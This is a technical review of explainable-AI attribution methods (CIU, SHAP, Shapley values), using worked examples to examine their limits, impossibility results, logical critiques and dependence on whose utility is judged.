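### From numbers to words

CI and CU always run from 0 to 1, so software can divide each range into intervals and assign a word to each interval. *Decision Theory Meets Explainable AI* does this for the function z = (√x + y²) / 2, with x = 0.1 and y = 0.2, which gives an output of 0.178. Varying x moves the output between 0.02 and 0.52, and varying y moves it between 0.158 and 0.658, so both inputs have a CI of 0.5. CU is 0.32 for x and 0.04 for y. In Främling's verbal explanation, the output is bad and both inputs are quite important, but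 x is "relatively bad" and y "extremely bad", so y is the main reason for the bad output.

He contrasts this with the slopes of the function at the same point, about 0.8 for x and 0.2 for y, which would make x look four times as important. He presumes that LIME would report something like these slopes, but it does so only with its binning switched off. Slope and range still differ, because a small increase in y has little effect at this point, while a large one has as much effect as x could.

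People choose the words used to describe CI and CU values. *Explanations of Black-Box Model Predictions by Contextual Importance and Utility* (Anjomshoae, Främling and Najjar, 2020) divides each measure into four equal intervals. The CI labels range from "not important" to "highly important", and the CU labels are "not typical", "unlikely", "typical" and "very typical". In py-ciu, the user can set both the thresholds and the texts. Labels can easily go wrong, as in the sample text for Johnny D, which mistakenly describes a CU of 0.56 as "higher than average utility" and a CU of 0.72 as "lower than average".

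The figures in the 2020 paper by Anjomshoae and colleagues should also be read with care. In its example of choosing a car, price has a CU of 0.67 on a range from 13 to 79, which implies an output of about 57. Power has a CU of 0.15 on a range from 14 to 78, which implies an output of about 24. By the paper's formula, these two values should be equal, because they are the same output for the same car.

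### Good for the class, or typical of it

"Good" is an odd word for a feature value when a model sorts things into classes such as iris species, where no class is better than another. Främling (2020), in *Explainable AI without Interpretable Model*, widens utility to cover how "good, favorable or typical" a value is for the output, and tests it on a well-known set of measurements from three species of iris.

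The flower he explains has sepals 7 cm long and 3.2 cm wide, and petals 6 cm long and 1.8 cm wide. A neural network gives it a probability of 0.830 of being Virginica, 0.158 of being Versicolor and 0.012 of being Setosa.

| Feature | CI, Virginica | CU, Virginica | CI, Versicolor | CU, Versicolor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 0.309 | 0.990 | 0.242 | 0.015 |
| Sepal width | 0.278 | 0.880 | 0.234 | 0.130 |
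| Petal length | 0.638 | 0.995 | 0.640 | 0.008 |
| Petal width | 0.448 | 0.729 | 0.388 | 0.302 |

Petal length has about the same importance for both species, but its utility reverses because its value is nearly the best possible for Virginica and nearly the worst possible for Versicolor. Främling interprets the high CU values as showing that all four features are typical of a Virginica. Readers can therefore use the table to answer both "why Virginica?" and "why not Versicolor?".

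A high CU is better described as "favourable to the classification" than as "typical". CU measures how close the model's probability is to the highest that this feature could produce. If the probability keeps rising with petal length, the longest petals in the data get a CU of 1, even though they are unusual. Johnny D's age is favourable, with a CU of 0.91, but untypical of survivors. A reader who wants to know whether a value is common in a class needs the distribution of values in that class, which CU does not use.

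The values also depend on the trained network. *Decision Theory Meets Explainable AI* explains the same flower with another network, which gives a similar probability for Virginica, 0.861. But the CU of sepal length is 0.660 instead of 0.990, which changes its label from "very typical" to "typical" on the four-word scale of Anjomshoae and colleagues.

### Two good reasons that cancel out

CIU works poorly when either of two features would be enough. Suppose a lender waives its deposit for anyone who has a guarantor or owns a home, and one applicant has both. The applicant could lose either one and still get the waiver. Neither feature can change the output by itself, so CI is 0 for both, and CU is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

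Främling's 2022 paper includes this case in its table for the OR function and gives both utilities as "NaN" (not a number). Taken literally, this explanation means that nothing about the applicant mattered to their getting the waiver. Shapley values do better here because they give each true input a contribution of +0.125, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculated. CI gives neither input any importance, which is the flaw in older methods that Štrumbelj and Kononenko set out to correct.

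Främling replies that CI and CU also work for groups of features. If both inputs vary together, the output covers its whole range, so the pair's CI and CU are both 1. He calls a named group an intermediate concept. The lender could define "security" as guarantor plus home ownership, and report that security is decisive and as good as it can be. py-ciu does this for a house-price model with 80 features, where "garage" and "basement" each combine several correlated columns that look unimportant individually.

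This solves the problem only for groups that someone has thought to define. The Shapley formula covers every subset of features automatically, though this takes a lot of computation, but with CIU a person has to suspect that guarantors and homes can substitute for each other. Främling prefers groups that suit the reader's vocabulary to groups found by studying how the features depend on each other, and the two may differ.

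An undefined CU can also mislead readers if software prints a number in its place. In Främling's 2023 paper, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For the person explained, race has a CI of 0.000, and the table also gives its CU as 0.000. The method defines a utility of 0 as the worst possible value. A reader who looked only at the CU column would conclude that the person's race counted against them as heavily as it could, when the model had not used it.

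The OR example also shows that CIU is not additive. When both inputs are true, the products CI × CU add up to 0 (counting the undefined ones as 0), while the output is 1. With "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one input is true, the products add up to 2 when the output is 1. The four CI values for Virginica add up to 1.67. Främling abandons additivity on purpose, because most models worth explaining have features that depend on each other. As a result, readers can't check a CIU chart by adding up its bars, or say what share of a refusal was due to income.

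### The choice of a range

CI and CU need a lowest and a highest value for every feature, though they don't need a baseline. Suppose one very rich person applies to the small lender, with an income of 2 on the scale where everyone else falls between 0 and 1. If the software takes its ranges from the data, income can now move the refused applicant's score from 0.34 to 0.94, and the highest possible score rises to 1.3. The CU of the applicant's income drops from 0.5 to 0.25 and its CI rises from 0.3 to 0.46, although neither the applicant nor the formula has changed. Income goes from having the least room for improvement to having the most. Among 1,000 applicants, the newcomer would change the Shapley value of income by less than 0.001, because that value depends on an average over the applicants rather than on a maximum.

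The income model provides one such case from real data. Capital gains have the highest average CI of the twelve features, 0.299, although few people in the data set have any. A large gain would greatly change almost anyone's prediction, so the figure correctly measures how much capital gains could affect a prediction, but it is less helpful as a measure of how much they usually do.

Users can set the ranges by hand, and Främling lists it as an advantage that CIU then needs no data set. But users must then make a choice much like the choice of a baseline. A lender that set the top of the income range at a modest level would make every applicant's income look better.

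Varying one feature at a time can also create impossible cases, such as a 25-year-old with 40 years of credit history. Främling acknowledges this and gives several replies. Some models, including random forests, never produce outputs beyond the range they learned, so unrealistic inputs cannot push yminᵢ or ymaxᵢ outside it. For other models, the software could discard samples that lie too far from the training data, which he leaves to future work. A CI above 1 is also a useful warning. In *Decision Theory Meets Explainable AI*, varying all the iris measurements together gives a CI of 1.11 for Virginica, above the true maximum of 1, which shows that the network's output goes outside the range from 0 to 1. He adds that unrealistic inputs cause similar difficulties for SHAP and LIME.

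The reply about random forests is only partly convincing, because an output can stay within bounds and still be meaningless. If the model gives the impossible 25-year-old a score of 0.9, that score becomes ymaxᵢ. SHAP also evaluates impossible combinations, but it averages over them, whereas a single one can set the scale for CI and CU.

### Getting the same information from SHAP

Someone who prefers signed scores can get much of what CIU adds by computing Shapley values against two baselines. The worst possible applicant (0 on every feature) as the baseline gave the refused applicant +0.30, +0.15 and +0.04. The best possible applicant (1 on every feature) gives −0.20, −0.15 and −0.16, which is the room for improvement on each feature with a minus sign. Subtracting the second set from the first gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which is CI. The same holds, up to the scale of the output, for any model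 that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, provided the two baselines use each feature's worst and best values. The methods differ mathematically only when features interact, as they do in the OR example.

Främling is right that one influence score is not enough, but two scores against well-chosen baselines can be enough. Främling and colleagues report in *Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values* that CIU and Shapley values give rather similar results when CIU is reduced to influence. CIU differs in reporting both importance and utility by default, so users don't have to think of a second baseline.

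A user of SHAP can also plot the output against one feature while the others stay fixed. The plot shows the lowest and highest outputs and the output at the feature's current value, and Främling recommends reading CI and CU off such plots. He treats this as evidence that his method is transparent, unlike methods that are black boxes themselves. It also means that a SHAP chart with such a plot beside each bar would contain everything in a CIU chart. But few people would study 80 plots for a model with 80 features, and two numbers for each feature or group are easier to take in.

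Unlike CI and CU, the plot also shows which value would have been better. Johnny D travelled with no siblings, and that value has a CU of 0.56, so a better one exists. The curve shows that, according to the model, his chances would have been better with one sibling aboard, although having none was more favourable for passengers of most other ages.

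## The view that signs do not show how the model would respond

An applicant who sees a negative score beside a feature may want to know whether to raise or lower its value. For the small lender this is easy to work out, because its formula is a weighted sum. Critics who study attribution with mathematics and logic argue that for most other models the sign doesn't show which change would help.

### A valley-shaped model

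A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Let the output be f(x) = 4(x − 0.5)², with x spread evenly from 0 to 1. The output is 1 at both ends and 0 in the middle, and its average is 1/3. If scores must add up to the output minus the average, the single feature's score has to be f(x) − 1/3.

| x | Output | Attribution | Slope | Effect of a small increase in x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
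| 0.1 | 0.64 | +0.31 | −3.2 | Output falls |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | −0.29 | −0.8 | Output falls |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | −0.29 | +0.8 | Output rises |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | +0.31 | +3.2 | Output rises |

At x = 0.1 the attribution is positive because the output is well above average, yet a small increase in x lowers the output. At x = 0.6 the attribution is negative, yet a small increase raises the output. Over the whole range, the sign of the attribution matches the direction of the effect for exactly half of the values of x, so using it to predict the effect of an increase is no better than chance.

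Checking whether the value is above or below average works for a weighted sum but fails here. At 0.4, the value is below average and the score is negative, which would imply that increasing the value raises the output, but doing so lowers the output. Contextual utility doesn't help either, since it is 0.64 at both 0.1 and 0.9.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorems cover every attribution method that satisfies completeness, also called local accuracy, and linearity. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes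 along a straight path from a baseline input to the instance.

In a model without interactions, the two properties together require the score of feature j to equal its function's value for the instance minus that function's average. The average depends on the function's behaviour everywhere, even though only its behaviour near the instance determines the effect of a small change.

Three imaginary lenders show what follows from this. Each scores applicants only on income, which is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the score changes linearly between the values in the table. The applicant has an income of 0.5.

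| Lender | Income 0 | Income 0.4 | Income 0.5 | Income 0.6 | Income 1 | Average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| C | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

Income has the same attribution for lenders A and B, but a small raise would help the applicant with A and hurt the applicant with B. Lenders A and C treat every income between 0.4 and 0.6 identically, but income's attribution is positive for one and negative for the other. The proof builds pairs like these for any instance, any score and any two kinds of local behaviour.

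The argument requires a rich model class. Whatever the model does in a neighbourhood of the instance, the class must also contain models that behave the same way there and continue piecewise linearly elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size meet this condition. The feature must also be able to vary continuously around the instance, and at least part of the baseline, even a single training example, must lie outside the neighbourhood.

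In the theorem, "no better than random guessing" means that two success rates add up to no more than 100%. The rates are for someone who sees only the attribution scores and has to decide whether the output rises or falls with income. One is their success rate on the rising model they do worst on, and the other is their success rate on the falling model they do worst on. A person who ignores the scores and answers "rises" 70% of the time has rates of 70% and 30%, which add up to 100%. The theorem proves that no rule for reading the scores can bring the total above 100%. Because lenders A and B have the same scores, any rule that is right more often about A is wrong more often about B.

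This result holds even if the rule uses the sizes of all the scores as well as their signs. It also applies to judging whether the model responds to a feature at all. As an example of the inference they reject, Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials, which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the survival results.

But the worst case is a demanding standard. Signs could be right for 95% of the models that people actually train, and the theorem would still hold. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculate an average over a family of very simple models, of which f(x) = ax² − x is the easiest to follow. They draw a from a standard normal distribution and look at x = 1, where the slope is 2a − 1. If the baseline values are centred on zero and their average square, m, lies between ½ and 1, the attribution is a(1 − m) − 1.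 The slope is positive when a exceeds ½, but the attribution is positive only when a exceeds 1/(1 − m), which is more than 2. The two signs therefore disagree for every a between ½ and 2, which happens in about 29% of draws. For the whole family, the paper gives a range of 25% to 50%. (The proposition doesn't state that the baseline must be centred on zero, but it needs this. If every baseline value were 0.9, the signs would disagree in fewer than 1% of draws of this model.)

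In almost all experiments with neural networks trained on eight standard data sets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing.

### What escapes the theorems

The construction does not work for linear models, because it needs a model like lender B's, which curves to give the same average. Linear models are only weighted sums, so none of them can curve this way.

The theorems also don't apply to the model's slope at the instance, because it isn't complete and doesn't depend on a baseline. The slope always gives the right direction for a small enough change, but it can mislead about larger ones. In the valley-shaped model, the slope at 0.45 is negative, yet moving from 0.45 to 0.6 raises the output from 0.01 to 0.04. LIME falls outside the theorems as well, so nobody has proved it unreliable in this way, but it has no guarantee of reliability either.

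The most dependable way to learn how a model would respond is to change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs it takes to find out whether a model responds to a feature at all, given a known limit on how fast its output can change. Suppose the output changes by at most one unit per unit of the feature, and the question is whether changing the feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. By their formula, five random trials detect such a response at least 92% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features.

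### Features that play no part in a prediction

A different criticism comes from logic. In a simple example, a lender approves business loans for applicants with collateral and personal loans for applicants with a guarantor, and refuses all others. One applicant wants a business loan and has a guarantor but no collateral, so the lender refuses.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, analyse this rule in the form (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₃). They start from sufficient sets of feature values, which guarantee a prediction whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one value makes it insufficient, and a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. For this applicant, the only such set is "business loan" and "no collateral", which together guarantee a refusal, though neither does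 so alone. The guarantor is therefore irrelevant.

If all eight combinations of values are equally common, the average output is ½, and the Shapley values are −¼ for the type of loan, −⅜ for collateral and +⅛ for the guarantor. The method can add the guarantor in four situations, but this changes the expected output in only two of them. When no other feature is known, adding the guarantor raises the expected output from ½ to ¾. When only the lack of collateral is known, adding the guarantor raises it from ¼ to ½. The Shapley weights for these two situations are ⅓ and ⅙, so the guarantor's Shapley value is ⅓ × ¼ + ⅙ × ¼ = ⅛.

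The opposite error, in which a relevant feature gets a Shapley value of zero, also occurs. If the applicant also had collateral, the lender would approve the loan, and the type of loan would be relevant because "business loan" and "collateral" form a minimal sufficient set. Its Shapley value would still be zero, because learning that it is a business loan raises the expected output by ¼ when only the collateral is known and lowers it by ¼ when only the guarantor is known.

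In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva argue that an irrelevant feature is never necessary for keeping or changing a prediction, whatever the sign of its score. In one of their examples, the output is 1 if the fourth feature is 1 and exactly two of the first three are 1. When all four are 1, the output is 0. The first three features get about −0.12 each and the fourth gets +0.17, the largest score, although it is irrelevant because the first three values already guarantee a 0. Because the prediction is 0 and the fourth feature's score is positive, a reader might wrongly think that this feature could help to change the prediction.

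They prove that such functions exist for any larger number of features. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) gives similar proofs. *Explainability is Not a Game*, a journal article that builds on Huang and Marques-Silva's work, examines all yes-or-no functions of four features. For more than 99% of them, an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score for some input, and for 1.9% an irrelevant feature gets the largest score. These figures are weak evidence about real models, because most of the functions are arbitrary tables of zeros and ones that nobody would train a model to imitate.

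The article's example of two decision trees is more troubling. Both trees predict how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. They predict one for any honours student and zero for other students who don't study arts. For non-honours arts students, the first tree predicts 4 or 7, depending on whether the student comes from a rural or an urban home, and the second predicts 2 or 3. The example concerns an urban honours student who studies science.

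| Feature | Score, first tree | Score, second tree |
|---|---|---|
| Honours student | 0 | +0.28 |
| Urban home | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Studies science | −0.50 | −0.22 |

Both trees predict 1 for this student for the same reason, but under the first tree the only relevant feature scores zero. The difference in scores comes entirely from the trees' predictions for arts students who are not on the honours programme. Lenders A and C differ in the same way, because a score depends on the model's predictions for cases unlike the one being explained.

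### Features that interact or overlap

Signs are even harder to interpret when features interact. In the model x₁ × x₂, if the two features are independent and centred on zero, each gets half of the output. For the instance (2, −0.5), the output is −1, so both features score −0.5, but increasing x₁ would lower the output while increasing x₂ would raise it.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that some of the difficulties come from the axioms behind the Shapley value, including additivity, and so persist however a method fills in missing features. They also show that the scores depend on which columns of the data count as features. If a data set contains an exact copy of one column and the method fills in missing values from similar cases, the copy adds no information but changes the weights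 in the average. With two features, each comes first in half of the possible orders, but once the second has a copy, the first comes before both the second and its copy in only a third of the orders.

Duplicating a feature can reverse the sign of another feature's Shapley value. For example, learning an applicant's income might raise the expected score by 0.3 when nothing else is known, but lower it by 0.2 once the repayment record is known. With these two features, income's Shapley value is ½ × 0.3 − ½ × 0.2 = +0.05. Adding a second copy of the repayment record changes neither the applicant nor the model's predictions, but income's value becomes ⅓ × 0.3 − ⅔ × 0.2 ≈ −0.03.

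An analyst who knows which column was derived from the other can avoid this by counting only the orders in which causes come before effects. Kumar and colleagues consider this reliance on prior knowledge a serious limitation. If the method instead fills in missing values while ignoring the known ones, it has to run the model on impossible inputs, and the scores then depend on the model's outputs for data unlike any it was trained on. Kumar and colleagues cite work in which researchers exploited this by building models that discriminated on real cases but behaved differently on SHAP's artificial ones, so that the explanations looked fair. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) has since proved separately that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

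### Whether a score has to answer these questions

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that relevance and average contribution are different standards, and that failing one doesn't show that a score fails the other. For example, the business applicant's guarantor had no part in the refusal but affects what the applicant can do next. Switching to a personal loan would be enough to get approval, but only because the applicant has a guarantor. The score of +⅛ reflects that guarantors help some applicants to this lender, which the logical definition of relevance leaves out. Still, a chart that lists the guarantor as a factor in this refusal is misleading, and the applicant has no way of knowing whether the score measures relevance or average contribution.

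*InstaSHAP* (2025) makes a similar reply about scores of zero. In the model cos(2πx₁) + sin(2πx₂), with both features spread evenly from −1 to 1, the Shapley value of x₁ is cos(2πx₁). This is zero at x₁ = 0.25, even though the model clearly uses x₁. To see whether a feature matters overall, one can check whether its score varies across inputs. This is a fair answer to people who expect one score to describe the whole model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know about the case at hand, because x₁ = 0.25 is one of the points where the curve is steepest.

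Others accept the logical criticism and change the value function, the rule that assigns a number to each set of known features. One option is to ignore correlations when filling in missing values. A feature the model never uses then scores zero, as in the removal firm's hiring model. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) mentions this as an argument for the option. Ignoring correlations makes no difference in the business applicant's example, because the features there are independent and the lender uses guarantors for other loans.

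*The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025) traces the flaws that Huang and Marques-Silva reported to the value function alone, and describes replacements that remove all of them. These replacements value a set of known features by whether it is sufficient for the prediction. In the simplest version, a set is worth 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. For the refused business applicant, the type of loan and the missing collateral then get ½ each and the guarantor gets 0, as the logical account requires.

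The repaired scores show how much each feature helped secure the prediction, but not whether it pushed the output up or down. Adding a feature to a sufficient set can never make the set insufficient, so no feature can get a negative score. The scores may also be slow to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete even for a class of logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley values are easy to calculate. Unless P = NP, no fast method can give correct scores for every circuit in that class.

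The simplest reply is that attribution was never meant to show how a model would respond to changed inputs. A contribution of +0.31 for x = 0.1 is correct under Štrumbelj and Kononenko's definition. This reply justifies the mathematics but is less convincing as a defence of common uses of attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues cite published methods that use SHAP or Integrated Gradients to decide which features to adjust to make outcomes fairer, and that decision depends on how the model would respond.

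### Null importance

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) start from the existence of different standards. They ask what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant, and call each answer a "null". A feature may have no statistical association with the outcome, or none once the other features are known. The best possible predictions may be no worse without it. The model's output may be unaffected by it, either everywhere or near one instance. Intervening on it may also have no effect on the outcome. Raskutti and colleagues treat these as separate questions rather than rival estimates of one quantity, and argue that researchers should compare two methods only if both address the same question.

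The valley-shaped model shows that two of them can differ. At x = 0.5 the slope is zero, so a tiny change in the feature has almost no effect on the output, although the feature's attribution is −0.33. At about x = 0.21 the attribution is zero, but the slope is −2.3.

Raskutti and colleagues show that a feature's Shapley value is zero if adding the feature never changes the value of any set of other features. They also show that a score of zero doesn't prove the feature has no such effect, because positive and negative contributions can cancel, as they did for the type of loan. They note that they have no evidence that such cancellation is common in practice. Their paper deals with zeros rather than signs, but the same averaging determines the sign. When a feature makes both positive and negative contributions, the sign of its score shows only which were larger in total after weighting.

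Averaging can also give a feature a nonzero score when a reader might expect zero. Suppose X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and only X₃ influences the outcome directly. Once X₃ is known, X₁ adds nothing to the prediction. X₁ still gets a positive score when Shapley values measure predictive power, because it improves the prediction in the orders where it is added before the other two features. *MinShap* (2026) uses this example to argue that Shapley values are unsuitable for choosing which features to keep. It proposes scoring each feature by its smallest contribution instead of its average, which gives X₁ a score of zero.

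Raskutti and colleagues tested both approaches on simulated data. On chains like this one, the version of Shapley values that measures predictive power did worse than all the other methods, while MinShap gave the intermediate features no importance. But when features mattered only in combination, MinShap gave every feature a score of zero, because none was useful on its own.

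## The view that good and bad depend on the person judging the outcome

A score that correctly predicted how a model would respond to a change still would not show whether anyone should welcome the response. Främling's example is Boston Housing, an old data set in which the typical value of a district's homes ranges from $5,000 to $50,000. A seller would give the lowest price a utility of 0 and the highest a utility of 1, while a buyer might do the opposite. A predicted price of $32,000 then has a utility of 0.6 for the seller and 0.4 for the buyer. A feature that contributed $9,000 to this price adds 0.2 to the seller's utility and takes 0.2 from the buyer's.

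The seller and the buyer share the model, the house and the baseline. Any attribution method that uses only these inputs, however it works, must return the same score for both people, so if a plus sign meant "good", it would be wrong for one of them. To classify a contribution as good or bad, a method also needs a particular person's utility function.

In the housing case this input is easy to supply. Both utility functions are straight lines of the form u = A × price + b, and Shapley values are linear, so a feature's score in utility is its score in dollars multiplied by A. The constant b cancels because every contribution is a difference. If A is negative, every sign reverses. A reader who knows what the person wants can do this conversion without thinking, which is why being female seems plainly favourable for a passenger on the Titanic. Loans are less clear because, although most applicants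 want approval, someone who would struggle to repay may be better off with a refusal.

One recent method seems to derive good and bad from the data themselves. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, compare the odds of default with and without knowledge of one characteristic, given the rest of the applicant's record. Suppose 10% of people with the same remaining record default, and knowing the applicant's use of credit raises the figure to 20%. The odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, and the natural logarithm of this factor, 0.81, is the weight of evidence. Positive values are adverse and negative values are favourable. The same characteristic can be either, depending on the rest of the record. In their simulation, whether an older credit file is favourable or adverse depends on how much of the available credit the applicant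 uses.

This method links the sign to actual defaults as well as to a model's output. But "adverse" still means adverse for a lender who would lose money. A debt collector looking for business could consider the same 0.81 favourable.

### When more is not better

Främling notes that utility functions could have any shape, but limits his theory to straight lines. Westberg and Främling (2021), in *Cognitive Perspectives on Context-based Decisions and Explanations*, describe one with a peak, where trousers that fit have a high utility and trousers that are too large or too small have a low one.

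When utility peaks at a particular outcome, the same attribution can be good, bad or neither. For example, a shop might use a model to predict the waist size of trousers after washing. The model starts from 30 inches and adds one inch for a loose cut and one for stretchy fabric, so it predicts 32 inches for a pair with both. Compared with a pair that has neither, each feature has a Shapley value of +1 inch for every shopper. A pair's utility to a shopper is 1 if it fits exactly and 0 if it is an inch or more too big or too small.

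| Shopper's waist | Utility with neither feature | With either one | With both | Each feature's score in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 inches | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 31 inches | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 inches | 0 | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |

For the 31-inch shopper, either feature alone would give a perfect fit, but both together would not. Each feature raises the shopper's utility by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if it is added second, so its average contribution is zero. The shop's model only adds its features up, but the features interact in their effect on the shopper's utility. No single multiplier converts a score in inches into the right score for all three people, so the attributions have to be recalculated with utility as the output.

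Sometimes the relevant circumstances are already among the model's features. In an example from Främling, −20°C is uncomfortable in a T-shirt and 20°C is uncomfortable in winter clothes. If a model predicts comfort from temperature and clothing, an attribution method can show that the effect of warmth depends on clothing, because the output is already close to a utility. A model that forecasts temperature has no information about what people are wearing, so its attribution scores can't show whether they would want warmer weather.

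Even one person choosing one object may need two utility functions. Westberg and Främling give the example of an American football team that played with deflated balls. A ball at 10.5 pounds per square inch is easier to grip than one at the legal 12.5, so its pressure is very good for throwing but very bad for someone who wants to follow the rules.

### Typical of a class or good for someone

When a model outputs the probability of a class, Främling uses that probability as the utility, which conveniently already runs from 0 to 1. The ends of the scale then mean "certainly not in the class" and "certainly in the class", so the scale measures how closely a case resembles the class as the model has learned it. A high utility for an iris's petals can therefore mean "typical of Virginica", in the sense of Virginica-like, but not "good".

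Whether resembling a class is good for a person depends on what follows from belonging to it, such as a treatment or a loan, and on how much the person cares about that consequence. A loan applicant usually benefits from resembling approved applicants, so it is easy to confuse "typical of approved applicants" with "good for me".

A positive influence can be bad for the person judging the outcome. For example, Patil and Främling recommend a reference level of 0 for an intrusion detector. Suppose a login at an odd hour has a contextual importance (CI) of 0.4 and a contextual utility (CU) of 0.3. With the default reference of 0.5, its influence is 0.4 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.08, which makes the odd hour look reassuring. With a reference of 0, its influence is +0.12, which more sensibly makes the odd hour a mild reason for suspicion. But "utility" here means the level of suspicion, which the network's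 owner wants to be as low as possible, so it would be wrong to read the plus sign as "good".

### Why the order of outcomes is not enough

Many classifiers first calculate the log-odds of a class, ln(p / (1 − p)), and then convert them to the probability p. A feature's attribution can be positive on one of these scales and negative on the other. This can happen even though both scales rank all cases in the same order, which might lead a person who only wants the highest possible chance of approval to expect that either scale would do.

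Take a model with two features and a baseline case in which neither has its present value:

| Features at their present value | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.500 |
| First only | 2 | 0.881 |
| Second only | 8 | 0.9997 |
| Both | 5 | 0.993 |

The first feature's Shapley value averages its effect without the second feature and its effect with it:

in log-odds: ½ × (2 − 0) + ½ × (5 − 8) = −0.5

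in probability: ½ × (0.881 − 0.500) + ½ × (0.993 − 0.9997) ≈ +0.19

The conversion from log-odds to probability is steep in the middle and almost flat near the ends. The rise of 2 in log-odds starts at even odds and adds 38 percentage points, while the fall of 3 happens close to certainty and lowers the probability by less than one point. The combined effect is therefore negative in log-odds but positive in probability.

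The reversal can happen only if the features interact. If the first feature changed the log-odds by the same amount with and without the second, both changes would have the same sign. Converting to probability preserves the direction of each change, so the average would keep its sign too. In the example, the first feature helps on its own but hurts when the second is present, and the choice of scale determines how much each effect contributes to the average.

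This holds for a single fixed baseline. When a method averages over a population, the sign of an attribution can differ between log-odds and probability, even in a model with one feature. Suppose the feature has three equally common values, which give log-odds of 0, 3 and 9. The average is 4, so the middle value scores −1. The corresponding probabilities are 0.500, 0.953 and almost 1, which average 0.817, so the middle value scores about +0.14 in probability.

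Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compared Shapley scores in log-odds and probability for models that add up two independent, normally distributed features. When both features are exactly average and the average log-odds are above zero, each feature scores 0 in log-odds but above 0 in probability. Their explanation is that learning a feature's value also removes uncertainty, which raises the expected probability even if the expected log-odds stay the same. Suppose the average log-odds are 1, the two features' contributions have standard deviations of 2 and 1, and the model approves anyone with a probability of at least one half. By their formulas, when both features are average, the more variable one scores 0 in log-odds, about +0.07 in probability and about +0.24 for the decision to approve.

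Kumar and Chandran point out that a bank can estimate its default rate from the model's probabilities and accept or reject an applicant based on the model's decision. The right scale depends on the purpose. A lender with thousands of loans may care about each percentage point of risk, while an applicant may care only about being approved.

Främling cites a 1947 proof from decision theory that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms has a utility function on an interval scale, where only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Changing these multiplies every Shapley value by the same positive number, so their signs don't change. "More is better" gives only an order, and many utility functions fit that order but give Shapley values with different signs.

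### Fitting an explanation to a decision

If explanations depend on what people want, a method could take their preferences as input. In *Rational Shapley Values*, Watson (2022) argues that the quality of an explanation depends on who requests it, but that some explanations are still better than others. In Watson's method, users list the actions open to them, the possible states of the world, the utility of each action in each state, and how likely they believe each state is. They then propose several reference groups, each with a contrasting outcome, such as applicants who got a loan. The method calculates ordinary Shapley values against each group and selects the group whose scores lead to the action with the highest expected utility.

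Watson's main example is Bert and Ernie, two imaginary diabetes patients with identical medical data and a high predicted progression of the disease. Bert can't imagine living without bread and pasta and would rather cut down on fat, while Ernie would rather give up carbohydrates than meat. Watson assumes that a low-fat diet is slightly better for losing weight and that a low-carbohydrate diet also lowers blood pressure. In Bert's explanation, body mass index scores 94.9 and blood pressure 29.2, compared with 42.6 and 66.9 in Ernie's. Each explanation therefore points to the diet that the patient could stick to.

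The utility function here selects the comparison, but the scores are still in units of predicted disease. Although a positive score is bad for both men, the calculation does not mark it as bad.

The method is most helpful when the standard baseline doesn't explain what the person wants to know. Ruth, another of Watson's examples, has a 0.73 predicted chance of success as a borrower, just under the bank's cut-off of 0.74. The average is 0.70, so ordinary Shapley values explain why she did better than average. Watson instead compares her with successful applicants who share her demographic characteristics. In log-odds, the loan's length then scores −0.115 and its amount +0.061. Ruth would rather change the terms of the loan than save more, so she learns that she should ask for a shorter loan. Her age has the largest negative score, −0.168, but she can't change it, so it isn't among the actions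 in her utility table.

Watson's rule for choosing the reference group is flawed because it selects the group with the highest expected reward, whether or not that group gives the best evidence. Suppose a defendant has a high score from a model that imitates COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, and is deciding whether to sue its makers for racial bias. Suing has a utility of 5 if the tool is biased and −1 if it isn't, and not suing has a utility of 0. If p is the probability of bias, the expected utility of suing is 5p − (1 − p) = 6p − 1. The rule therefore selects the reference group that makes bias look most likely.

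Watson gives three replies to the charge of confirmation bias. There may be no cases that fit the group a user wants, small groups give unstable estimates that would fail a proper test, and users have to state their choices openly. The first two don't help when someone picks a large group to get the answer they want. The third is better, since an opponent can at least see the choice and try another.

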